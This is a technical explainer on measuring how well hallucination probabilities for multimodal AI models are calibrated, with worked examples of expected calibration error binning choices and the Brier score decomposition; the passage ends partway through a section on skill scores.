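# Calibration of Hallucination Predictions in Multimodal Models: Expected Calibration Error and the Brier Score on Small Samples

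## What does it mean for a hallucination prediction to be calibrated?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in images, video or sound as well as text, and usually answers in text. Its answers sometimes contain hallucinations, which are claims that the picture or recording does not support. Nobody can check every answer by hand, so developers try to give each one a hallucination probability, a number from 0 to 1 for the chance that the answer is hallucinated. These predictions are calibrated if the probabilities match how often the answers are hallucinated. For example, among answers given a probability of 0.2, about one in five should be hallucinated.

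Researchers usually test calibration with two scores. The expected calibration error averages the gaps between predicted and observed hallucination rates, and the Brier score averages the squared difference between each answer's predicted probability of hallucination and the actual outcome. Both need answers that someone has already labelled as hallucinated or sound, and researchers often have only a few hundred.

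### What counts as a hallucination, and in what unit

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, define a hallucination as content that the input image does not support or that contradicts it. In one item from their dataset, SHEEP, the model MiniCPM-V received a photograph and a question in French asking what the black sheep was doing. It answered that the black sheep was grazing, and that its lowered head showed it was busy feeding on the lawn. All three annotators who compared the answer with the photograph marked the words for "black sheep" and "graze the grass" as inventions, the label for things that are not present in the image. Two of them also marked the words in between, and only one marked the whole answer.

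The definition concerns what an answer asserts, so omitting something is not a hallucination. The SHEEP annotators also accepted hedged phrases such as "it looks like", but they marked factual claims as hallucinations if the image could not verify them, even if the claims might be true.

The hallucination rate depends heavily on whether one counts per answer, per object, per claim or per stretch of text. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports two rates for short captions written by the model LLaVA. Of the objects that the captions mentioned, 10.5% were absent from the image, while 32.7% of the captions mentioned at least one absent object. The second rate is higher because a caption that names several objects has several chances to include an absent one. If a caption names four objects, and each has an independent 10% chance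 of being absent, the chance that at least one is absent is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

Some work uses much finer units. *HalLoc* (2025) presents detectors that give a hallucination probability to each token, which is a word or part of one. The shared task described in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked teams for a probability for every character. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for text models, labels only whole responses, because finer units are hard to define consistently across summaries, code and question answering. Calibration can be tested with any of these units, as long as the probability and the label refer to the same one. For example, a probability of 0.1 that is right for one object would be far too low for a whole caption that mentions many objects.

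### Where the probability comes from

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for its stated confidence, which the model writes out (e.g. "80% sure"). This works even with commercial models whose internals are closed.

Token probability comes from inside. A model produces its answer token by token and assigns a probability to each, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. *SECOND* (2025) defines the hallucination probability as one minus that product:

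P(hallucinated) = 1 − P(y₁) × P(y₂) × … × P(y_L),

where each factor is the probability of a token given the image, the question and the tokens before it. This is a poor probability for long answers. If every token has probability 0.95, an answer of 10 tokens gets a hallucination probability of 0.40 and an answer of 50 tokens gets 0.92, whatever the image shows. Much of the missing probability belongs to other wordings of the same content. Averaging over the length removes the worst of this, though the result then no longer has an obvious reading as a chance of anything. Token probability also serves in a hybrid method known as P(true): the model sees its own answer, has to choose between "true" and "false", and the researcher reads off the probability of "true".

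A third source is agreement between repeated samples. The researcher asks the model the same question, say, ten times with some randomness, groups the answers by meaning, and treats a wide spread of meanings as a warning. The spread is usually measured as entropy, which can exceed 1, so the researcher has to use labelled answers to convert it to a probability. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) fitted such a conversion on at most 60 items per benchmark.

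The probability can also come from a hallucination detector, a separate model that scores the first model's output. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests models that return the probability that a response contains a given type of hallucination, and counts the response as hallucinated when the probability exceeds 0.5. The models' providers describe the number as a probability estimate or a calibrated score, which is a testable claim.

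A result for one of these sources does not apply to another. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the same model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

### The definition of calibration

Written as a formula, a predictor of hallucinations is calibrated if

P(hallucinated | predicted probability = p) = p

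for every value p that it gives out. Among all the answers with a predicted 0.2, a fifth are hallucinated; among those with 0.9, nine in ten are. The condition concerns groups of answers. A single answer with a prediction of 0.2 is either hallucinated or sound, and neither outcome shows the 0.2 to be wrong.

Papers state the calibration condition differently. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, code a sound output as 1 and a hallucination as 0, the reverse of the coding that suits a hallucination probability. A more important difference is whether calibration is measured on the hallucination probability, p, or on the confidence of the detector's decision, which is the larger of p and 1 − p. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* uses the decision's confidence. Predictions of 0.1 and 0.9 then both count as decisions with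 confidence 0.9, and errors on the two sides can cancel. Suppose a detector gives 0.1 to 100 answers, of which 20 are hallucinated, and 0.9 to another 100, all of them hallucinated. Its decisions are right 80 times in the first group and 100 times in the second, so 90% are right overall, which matches the confidence of 0.9 even though both hallucination probabilities are too low by 0.1.

### From confidence in correctness to hallucination probability

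Most studies ask how likely an answer is to be correct, and it is tempting to turn a confidence c into a hallucination probability by taking 1 − c. *OpenHalDet* does this with P(true). In general, though, the chance of a hallucination among answers with calibrated confidence c is

P(hallucinated) = a(1 − c) + bc,

where a is the share of wrong answers that contain a hallucination and b is the share of right answers that do. This equals 1 − c at every level of confidence only if a is 1 and b is 0. In words, every wrong answer must count as a hallucination, and no right answer may contain one.

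A model's confidence c that its answer is correct often cannot be converted into a hallucination probability by taking 1 − c, because wrong answers may contain no hallucination and correct answers may contain one. If a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.7 and exactly 70 are correct, its confidence in its correctness is perfectly calibrated. But if 18 of the 30 wrong answers contain something the image does not support, the other 12 only omit part of what the question asked for or decline to answer, and no correct answer contains a hallucination, then 1 − c gives a hallucination probability of 0.30 when the true rate is 0.18, a calibration gap of 12 percentage points. Hallucinations in correct answers can instead make 1 − c too low, since a model may count the chairs correctly and also mention a cat that is not there.

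The difference between a wrong answer and a hallucination matters more for some tasks than for others. Seifi and colleagues treat wrong answers to multiple-choice and short questions as hallucinations. For longer answers they refer only to errors, which included omissions and overcautious non-answers. Even for short answers, treating every error as a hallucination seems doubtful when the question requires reasoning. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) separates failures of perception from reasoning errors that follow a correct perception. Few people would call it a hallucination if a model read every number on a chart correctly and then subtracted them wrongly.

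*OpenHalDet* makes the conversion work by definition. It sorts responses into correct, hallucinated and abstaining, and drops the abstentions before scoring. Every remaining error then counts as a hallucination, so 1 − c is the right target, but "hallucination" now means the same as "mistake".

### Calibration and discrimination

A calibrated predictor can still be no help in finding hallucinated answers. That requires discrimination, the ability to give hallucinated answers higher scores than sound ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

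Four answers are enough to show the difference. Two are hallucinated and two are sound, so the base rate, the share of answers that are hallucinated, is 0.5.

| Answer | Outcome | Constant predictor | Sorting predictor | Mixed predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hallucinated | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | hallucinated | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | sound | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | sound | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
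| AUROC | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

The constant predictor is perfectly calibrated on these four answers because it gives each one a score of 0.5 and half of them are hallucinated, but its scores don't show which answers to distrust. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a model that always predicts its average accuracy can look well calibrated. The sorting predictor scores both hallucinated answers above both sound ones, so its AUROC is 1, but it is badly calibrated because none of the answers it scores at 0.6 is hallucinated. Halving all its scores would change its calibration but not its AUROC, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

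For the mixed predictor, comparing each hallucinated answer with each sound one gives four pairs. Three are in the right order and one is not, because answer 2 scores below answer 3, so the result is 0.75. The predictor's calibration is impossible to judge because each predicted value occurs only once, so the observed rate at that value can only be 0 or 1. Real predictors often produce nearly as many different values as there are answers, so calibration tests have to pool answers with similar predictions.

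Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful than calibration once a system is in use, which seems too strong. A team that can review 50 answers a day needs only a good ranking to choose which ones to review. It needs calibrated probabilities to tell a user how far to trust an answer, or to weigh the harm of a missed hallucination against the effort of a needless check.

### The test sets, and why the samples are small

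Four test sets recur in this field. POPE (Li, Du and colleagues) asks yes/no questions such as whether there is a chair in the image, with equal numbers of present and absent objects. The absent objects are picked at random, because they are common, or because they often appear alongside what the image shows. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has 1,004 images, with 4,924 questions on whether an object exists, 7,628 on attributes such as colour or number, and 1,664 on whether two objects touch. The correct answer to every existence question is "no". *HALLUSIONBENCH* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has 1,129 handwritten yes/no questions on 346 images, including optical illusions, charts, maps and pictures that the team edited to change the right answer. SHEEP has 20,000 answers and captions in Chinese, English, French and Italian, with hallucinations marked character by character.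 Most come from five models, and people wrote 1,600 of them.

Labels are expensive when answers are free text. SHEEP used 12 annotators for each language (11 for French), who each labeled about 1,250 items in a month at roughly €15 an hour. Yes/no questions avoid most of this expense because one answer key works for every model. With free-form questions, each new model writes new answers, which someone has to label before anyone can test the model's confidence in them.

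Researchers then divide their test data into smaller groups. The SHEEP test data is split by language and by how the items were selected, leaving 352 to 490 items in each group. HallusionBench has 80 to 206 questions per category, and its 96 map questions fall into three conditions (no image, original image, edited image) of 32 each. Seifi and colleagues used sets of 218, 200 and 60 items, among others. Video data is even scarcer. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) bases its final tests on 34 videos from one benchmark and 250 from another.

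Even a sample of a few hundred items can provide very little evidence about the predictions that matter most. If a detector assigns a hallucination probability above 0.8 to only 12 answers, relabeling one of them changes the observed hallucination rate in that group by about 8 percentage points.

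## How is the expected calibration error computed from a reliability curve?

To test calibration, researchers group answers with similar predictions into bins. A reliability curve plots the observed hallucination rate in each bin against the predicted rate, and the expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the curve as one number.

### Building the curve

Suppose a hallucination detector has scored 200 answers about photographs, and annotators have labelled all of them. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the detector outputs only five different probabilities, so each can have its own bin.

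| Predicted probability | Answers | Hallucinations predicted | Hallucinations found | Observed rate | Gap (observed minus predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 4 | 12 | 0.15 | +0.10 |
| 0.10 | 60 | 6 | 9 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| 0.20 | 30 | 6 | 9 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 8 | 6 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| All (mean 0.155) | 200 | 31 | 41 | 0.205 | +0.05 |

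The predicted number of hallucinations is the predicted probability times the number of answers. At a probability of 0.05, for example, 80 answers should contain 4 hallucinations, but the annotators found 12.

The reliability curve has one point per bin, with the mean prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. Here the points at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 lie above the diagonal, and those at 0.40 and 0.70 lie below it. The curve is flatter than the diagonal because the predictions run from 0.05 to 0.70, while the observed rates run only from 0.15 to 0.50.

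The ECE cannot be computed from the curve alone. The curve does not show how many items each bin holds, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. In the example, the point at 0.70 is the farthest from the diagonal but represents only 10 answers. Some papers print a histogram of the counts under the curve. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* for text models that solve maths problems.

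### The formula and its origin

The ECE is the average size of the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |h_b − p_b|,

where the sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the number of answers in total, h_b is the observed hallucination rate in the bin, and p_b is the mean predicted probability there. For the 200 answers this gives

The expected calibration error is the average gap between the mean predicted probability of hallucination and the observed hallucination rate in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. For example, if five bins hold 80, 60, 30, 20 and 10 predictions and have gaps of 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, the error is (80 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.20) / 200 = 18/200 = 0.09.

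In other words, the predicted probability of an average answer is 9 percentage points away from the observed rate in its bin.

The gap between a bin's mean confidence and its accuracy has to be multiplied by the bin's share of the sample, a step that is easy to forget. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives an example of a bin with a mean confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.75, and counts its contribution to the ECE as 0.17, which is the unweighted gap. If the bin held 10 of 200 answers, it would contribute 0.0085.

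The usual reference for the ECE is Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, although the same researchers had already given the formula in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014). They wanted to compare recalibration methods, which adjust a classifier's probabilities after training. Their ECE is for yes/no outcomes, so it applies directly to hallucinations. In each of ten bins, it compares the fraction of positive cases with the mean predicted probability of a positive case.

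Because their image and text classifiers chose among many classes, Guo and colleagues instead binned the probability of the chosen class and compared it with the accuracy of the choice. For a hallucination detector, this means binning its confidence in its decision instead of the hallucination probability. With four bins of equal width, the ECE of the 200 answers is 0.09 for hallucination probabilities and 0.07 for decision confidence. The second is lower because the answers with hallucination probabilities of 0.40 and 0.70 then share a bin, and their errors cancel exactly.

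Guo and colleagues also define the quantity that the ECE estimates, which in the terms used here is the average of |P(hallucinated | predicted probability = p) − p| over all the predictions the detector would ever make. If predictions can take any value between 0 and 1, we can't compute this average from a finite sample, so we use the binned ECE to approximate it. For this reason, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the E as "estimated".

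### Gaps of opposite sign cancel within a bin

The ECE of the 200 answers depends on how they are binned. With two bins split at 0.5, the lower bin holds 190 answers, with 24 hallucinations predicted and 36 found, an excess of 12. The upper bin holds the 10 answers at 0.70, with 2 fewer hallucinations than predicted. The ECE is (12 + 2)/200 = 0.07. With a single bin, the excess is 41 − 31 = 10 and the ECE is 10/200 = 0.05.

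The detector is the same in each case. The calibration error falls because the answers at 0.40 had 2 fewer hallucinations than predicted, and in the wider bin this shortfall offsets part of the excess among the answers at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. Merging bins whose gaps have the same sign does not change the error. In this example, three or more equal-width bins always give 0.09 because they put 0.20 and 0.40 in different bins.

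Merging bins can never raise the ECE. Each bin's contribution, multiplied by N, is the absolute difference between the number of hallucinations found and the number predicted. If two bins have differences x and y, they contribute |x| + |y| when separate and |x + y| when merged, which is never larger. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove more generally that a predictor's binned calibration error is never greater than its true error. That general result holds for the whole population of possible answers, but in a sample of a few hundred, chance can push the ECE above the true error.

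The guarantee covers only bins made by merging other bins, so three bins can give a lower ECE than two. With cuts at 0.5 and 0.8, the 200 answers still have an ECE of 0.07, whereas a single cut at 0.3 gives 0.09.

In the worst case, a bin can hide nearly all of the error in its predictions. Suppose a detector gives 0.49 to 50 answers, all of them hallucinated, and 0.51 to another 50, all of them sound. A bin from 0.4 to 0.6 has a mean prediction of 0.50 and an observed rate of 0.50, so its gap is zero, though every prediction is wrong by 0.51. Kumar and colleagues show that an example of this kind exists for any set of bins. Few detectors would rank answers exactly backwards like this, but they also found a milder effect in practice. They recalibrated an image classifier and tested it on 25,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its calibration error appeared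 to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

### A lower limit for checking published figures

With a single bin, the ECE is the absolute difference between the mean prediction and the base rate. Merging bins never increases the ECE, so this is the lowest value any set of bins can give on the same answers. If a paper reports the mean prediction and the base rate, readers can check that its ECE is at least as large as the difference between them.

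Ni and colleagues report accuracy, mean confidence and ECE. Before the training they studied, the text model Qwen3-8B stated an average confidence of 0.995 on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and got 79.8% of them right. The difference is 0.197, which matches the reported ECE of 0.196 within rounding. Because the model's confidence was nearly always close to 1, the ECE adds almost no information beyond accuracy and mean confidence.

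After training, the model's mean stated confidence was 0.997 and its accuracy was 85.2%, so the ECE should be at least the difference, 0.145, but the paper reports 0.059. Ni and colleagues probably computed accuracy over all responses, but mean confidence and ECE only over responses with a valid confidence score. The low ECE would then cover only an easier part of the test, because the model would have been right at least 93.8% of the time when it gave a valid score and less than 85.2% of the time when it didn't.

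### Equal-width or equal-count bins

Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) note in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that the 2015 definition by Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues leaves the binning ambiguous. Predictions are sorted and partitioned into ten bins, which could have equal widths or equal numbers of items. Guo and colleagues chose equal width, and in 2022 Roelofs and colleagues described 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice.

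Equal-width bins are easy to compare between papers, but they can hold very uneven numbers of answers. With ten bins that each include their upper edge, 140 of the 200 answers fall in the lowest bin and six bins are empty. The ECE then depends mostly on the lowest bin, where any errors of opposite sign cancel.

Equal-count bins avoid this because they are narrow where predictions are common. Nixon and colleagues ranked recalibration methods for an image classifier using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins, and checked how well the rankings agreed. The mean rank correlation was 0.59 with equal-count bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both are well below 1, so a finding that one method is better calibrated than another may depend on the number of bins used.

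When many predictions have the same value, the ECE from equal-count bins can depend on how those predictions are split. Dividing the 200 answers into five bins of 40 means splitting the 80 answers at 0.05 between two bins, and the predictions don't determine which answers go in which bin. If the hallucinated answers are spread evenly among those with the same prediction, the ECE is 0.08. If all 12 hallucinated answers at 0.05 fall in the same bin, it is 0.10, so the order of the rows in a spreadsheet can change the result. Keeping equal predictions in the same bin avoids this, but makes the bin counts unequal.

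The default number of bins also varies between software packages: 15 in Lightning AI's *Calibration Error*, 20 in PyHealth's ECE function, and 5 in scikit-learn's *calibration_curve*. Readers therefore cannot infer the number if a paper leaves it out. The best choice for a few hundred items depends on how much of the measured gap is due to chance.

### Predictions that fall on a bin edge

If a bin edge is at 0.40, a prediction of exactly 0.40 could go into the bin on either side. Guo and colleagues include the upper edge in each bin, so it goes into the lower one. If the 200 answers are split into two bins at 0.40, their rule puts the 20 answers at 0.40 with the lower predictions, and the ECE is 0.07. The opposite rule puts them with the answers at 0.70, and the ECE is 0.09.

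The rule for values on a bin edge hardly matters for token probabilities, because a value such as 0.4173 almost never lies exactly on an edge. It matters more for stated confidence, because models tend to repeat a few round figures such as 0.8 or 0.9, which are also the edges of ten equal-width bins. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three text models for their confidence. Most of the responses had one of a few high values, and fewer than 5% were below 0.5. Changing the edge rule can therefore move a large part of a sample into another bin.

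The bins should also cover both ends of the scale, 0 and 1. As written, Guo and colleagues' rule excludes 0 from the lowest bin, so a prediction of exactly 0 has no bin. Kumar and colleagues solve this by including 0 in the first bin. Pesaranghader and Li write their top bin as running from 0.9 up to but not including 1, which leaves out a confidence of exactly 1. That would be a serious omission for a model whose confidence is often 100%. Even a clearly stated rule can put predictions in the wrong bin when it is coded, because computers store most decimals inexactly. For example, an edge calculated as 3 × 0.1 usually comes out slightly above 0.3.

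When the predictions take only a few distinct values, the simplest solution is to give each value its own bin, as in the table. This avoids having to choose bin edges and keeps errors at different predicted values from cancelling within a bin, though some bins may contain very few predictions.

### Absolute, squared and largest gaps

The ECE uses absolute gaps. Kumar and colleagues instead take the square root of the weighted average of the squared gaps. This gives large gaps more influence, which Roelofs and colleagues prefer because extremely poor predictions tend to do more harm. The squared gaps also make up one part of the Brier score.

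Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues introduced the maximum calibration error alongside the ECE. It is the largest gap in any bin, regardless of the bin's size. The R package documented in *Package {probcal}* (Marinho, 2026) offers the average calibration error (ACE), which averages the absolute gaps with equal weight for every non-empty bin. Nixon and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their adaptive calibration error, which has equal-count bins.

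| Measure | One bin per value | Two bins, split at 0.5 | One bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (absolute gaps, weighted) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Root of the weighted mean squared gap | 0.096 | 0.076 | 0.05 |
| Maximum gap | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Unweighted mean gap | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The rule about merging does not apply to the unweighted mean, which rises when the five bins are merged into two. With two bins, the 10 answers at 0.70 have as much influence on the mean as the other 190 combined.

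The maximum gap is useful when one badly calibrated region could do serious damage, but on a small sample a single label can change it substantially. Here it depends only on the 10 answers at 0.70. If an annotator changed the label of one of those answers from sound to hallucinated, the maximum gap would fall from 0.20 to 0.10.

### The direction of the error

The ECE drops the signs of the gaps, so a value of 0.09 could come from a detector that predicts too many hallucinations or too few. The signed gap, observed rate minus predicted probability, shows the direction. Over all 200 answers it is +0.05, because the detector predicted 31 hallucinations and 41 occurred.

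A signed average can also hide errors. If the detector's developers added 0.05 to every prediction, the average gap would be zero, but the ECE with one bin per value would still be 0.055. The signed gaps of the separate bins are more useful because they show that the original predictions were too low for the 170 answers at 0.20 or below and too high for the other 30. The first error matters more to a user who planned to trust every answer with a prediction of 0.05, since one in seven of those answers would be hallucinated instead of one in twenty.

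Which side of the diagonal indicates overconfidence depends on what the curve plots. In the usual plot of accuracy against confidence, an overconfident model's points lie below the diagonal, because the model is right less often than it claims. In a plot of hallucination rate against hallucination probability, they lie above it, because a model that is too sure of an answer gives it too low a hallucination probability. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) describes points above the diagonal as overconfident, but its plots show accuracy, so those points are underconfident.

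For a separate detector, "overconfidence" can also refer to the detector's verdicts, and the two meanings can conflict. In the example, half of the answers with a predicted hallucination probability of 0.70 were hallucinated. The detector was overconfident in its verdict that they were hallucinated but underconfident in the answers. It is clearer to say that the hallucination probability was too high.

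## What does the Brier score measure that the calibration error does not?

The Brier score depends on calibration and also on how well the predictions separate hallucinated answers from sound ones. The ECE only covers calibration.

### The formula and its origin

For N answers with predicted hallucination probabilities p_i and outcomes y_i (1 for hallucinated, 0 for sound), the score is the average squared difference:

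BS = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)².

The Brier score ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better. An answer with a prediction of 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the sum of squared differences if it is sound and 0.9025 if it is hallucinated. In the example, the sum over all 200 answers is 32.7, and dividing by 200 gives a Brier score of 0.1635. About a third of the sum comes from the 12 hallucinated answers for which the detector predicted 0.05.

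The Brier score needs no bins, so two people who score the same predictions always get the same number. A study can also use either the confidence that an answer is right or the probability that it is wrong and get the same score, because replacing p with 1 − p and y with 1 − y leaves every squared difference unchanged.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters from misstating their beliefs to get better marks. His version adds up the squared differences for both outcomes (rain and no rain), so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score. On his scale, the 200 answers would have a score of 0.327.

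### The true probability gives the best expected score

Suppose an answer has a true probability q of being hallucinated, and the detector predicts p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the prediction, and the first is zero only when p = q, so any other prediction scores worse on average. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

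Squaring the differences is essential because, as Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, with absolute differences the best prediction is 0 whenever q is below one half. A detector would then score best by giving a probability of 0 to an answer with a 40% chance of being hallucinated.

The formula also implies, as Hoessly (2025) points out in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, that a prediction off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true probability and the direction of the error. Because only the size of the error matters, the Brier score can favor a prediction that users would not. For an answer with a 10% chance of being hallucinated, a prediction of 0 has a better expected score (0.10) than a prediction of 0.25 (0.1125), but many users would prefer the second because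 the first rules out a hallucination altogether. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, gives an infinite penalty to a prediction of 0 when the answer turns out to be hallucinated.

### A constant prediction can have zero ECE

The ECE is not strictly proper, because true probabilities have no calibration error in the long run, but neither do many less informative predictions. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 5% chance of being hallucinated and the other half have a 36% chance. A detector that can tell the two halves apart can predict 0.05 and 0.36, while one that has only the average rate can predict 0.205 for every answer. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the expected Brier score is 0.139 for the first and 0.163 for the second.

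On a labelled sample, the constant has a lower ECE than even honest probabilities. Predicting 0.205 for each of the 200 answers gives an ECE of exactly 0, against 0.09 for the detector, but doesn't distinguish one answer from another. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the same trick for a classifier with many classes. Replacing the top probability for every item with the classifier's overall accuracy reduces its ECE to zero without changing its choices.

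Good calibration does not bring the Brier score to zero, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes, because a calibrated prediction of 0.3 still differs from an outcome of 0 or 1.

### The three parts of the score

The meteorologist A. H. Murphy split the Brier score into three terms in 1973, and the two-line proof above already contains most of the derivation. Take a bin in which every answer has the same prediction p_b and a share h_b of the answers is hallucinated. The average squared difference in the bin is h_b(1 − p_b)² + (1 − h_b)p_b², the same expression as before with h_b in place of q, so it equals

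(p_b − h_b)² + h_b(1 − h_b).

Now average over the bins, weighting each by its share of the answers, and write h for the base rate. The average of h_b is h, and the average of h_b² is h² plus the average of (h_b − h)². This gives

BS = Σ (n_b/N)(h_b − p_b)² − Σ (n_b/N)(h_b − h)² + h(1 − h).

The first sum is the calibration term. The second is the resolution term, which measures how far the bins' hallucination rates lie from the base rate. The last term is the base-rate variance, which depends only on how many answers are hallucinated. Many papers call the calibration term "reliability", although a lower value is better.

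| Predicted probability | Answers | Observed rate | Squared gap | Squared distance from base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 0.15 | 0.0100 | 0.0030 |
| 0.10 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.0030 |
| 0.20 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.0100 | 0.0090 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.0100 | 0.0090 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.0400 | 0.0870 |
| Weighted average | 200 | 0.205 | 0.00925 | 0.00873 |

The base-rate variance is 0.205 × 0.795 = 0.16298, so the score is 0.00925 − 0.00873 + 0.16298 = 0.1635.

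In the table, answers at 0.05 and 0.10 are hallucinated equally often, as are answers at 0.20 and 0.40, so the detector's five predicted probabilities distinguish only three levels of risk. Half of the resolution term comes from the 10 answers at 0.70. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which applies the decomposition to language models' ratings of their own answers, leaves out bins with fewer than 10 items. If there were one fewer answer at 0.70, that rule would remove about half of this detector's resolution.

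Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives each term a more practical meaning by comparing three sets of predictions for the same answers. The detector's own predictions score 0.1635. Recalibrated predictions, which replace the detector's number with the observed rate in each bin, score 0.1543. Predicting the base rate every time scores 0.1630. The calibration term is the first score minus the second, which is how much recalibration would lower the detector's score. The resolution term is the third minus the second, which is how much the recalibrated detector would improve on predicting the base rate.

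Recalibration can remove the calibration term, but according to the forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert, it can't improve resolution. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an image model that identifies cancerous white blood cells with about 94% accuracy. Its probabilities were too cautious, and recalibrating them cut the calibration term from 0.036 to 0.005 without changing any classification.

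A detector with a calibration term of zero can still be improved. Suppose 30 answers are recalibrated to 0.30, but 15 of them have a 50% chance of being hallucinated and the other 15 have a 10% chance. The prediction of 0.30 matches the group's average but is wrong for every answer in it. A detector that could tell the two halves apart and predicted 0.50 and 0.10 would lower the expected Brier score in this group by 0.04. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, discusses this as grouping loss, the loss from giving items the same prediction when the available information could separate them. This loss may be large for hallucinations because the answer and the image already exist, so a careful person can often check one against the other, whereas a weather forecaster cannot look at tomorrow's weather.

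### What the calibration term implies for the ECE

The ECE is the weighted average of the gaps, and the calibration term is the weighted average of their squares. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so with the same bins

ECE ≤ √(calibration term).

For the 200 answers, the ECE is 0.09 and its upper limit is √0.00925 = 0.096. The two would be equal if all the gaps had the same size. The ECE is also at least as large as the calibration term, because no gap exceeds 1, so squaring a gap never makes it larger.

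Because the calibration term squares the errors, it can look much smaller than they are. If every prediction is off by 10 percentage points, the term is 0.01. The white-blood-cell model's term of 0.036 corresponds to a typical gap of 19 percentage points, and its term of 0.005 after recalibration still corresponds to a gap of 7.

### Bins that mix different predictions

Murphy's three terms add up exactly only if all the answers in a bin have the same predicted probability. When a bin mixes different values, researchers use its average prediction. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that this requires two more terms:

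BS = calibration − resolution + base-rate variance + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance.

The within-bin variance measures how much the predictions in a bin differ from their average. The within-bin covariance, which includes a factor of 2, measures whether the hallucinated answers in a bin tend to have higher predictions than the other answers.

With the 200 answers in two bins split at 0.5, the calibration term falls to 0.0058 and the resolution term to 0.0046. Together with the base-rate variance, they give a score of 0.1642, which is 0.0007 too high. This error is the difference between the within-bin variance, 0.0108, and the covariance, 0.0115. The error is small here, but Stephenson and colleagues found that the three terms exceeded the true score by up to 25% for forecasts of sea surface temperature when they used few bins.

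They suggest counting the extra within-bin terms as part of the resolution, since recalibration cannot easily remove them. Siegert's method of subtracting scores puts them in the calibration term. Two papers can therefore correctly report different calibration and resolution values for the same predictions. If a paper's three terms do not add up to its Brier score, omitted within-bin terms are the first explanation to check. The Brier score itself is unaffected because it is computed without bins.

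### Skill scores and the base rate

A prediction that always equals the base rate of hallucination, h, has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is the base-rate variance, h(1 − h). This is 0.25 when half of the answers are hallucinated and 0.0475 when 5% are. A detector that scores 0.20 is therefore clearly better than the constant prediction at the 50% rate, while one that scores 0.06 is worse than it at the 5% rate.

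The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the score with that of the constant:

skill = 1 − BS / (h(1 − h)).

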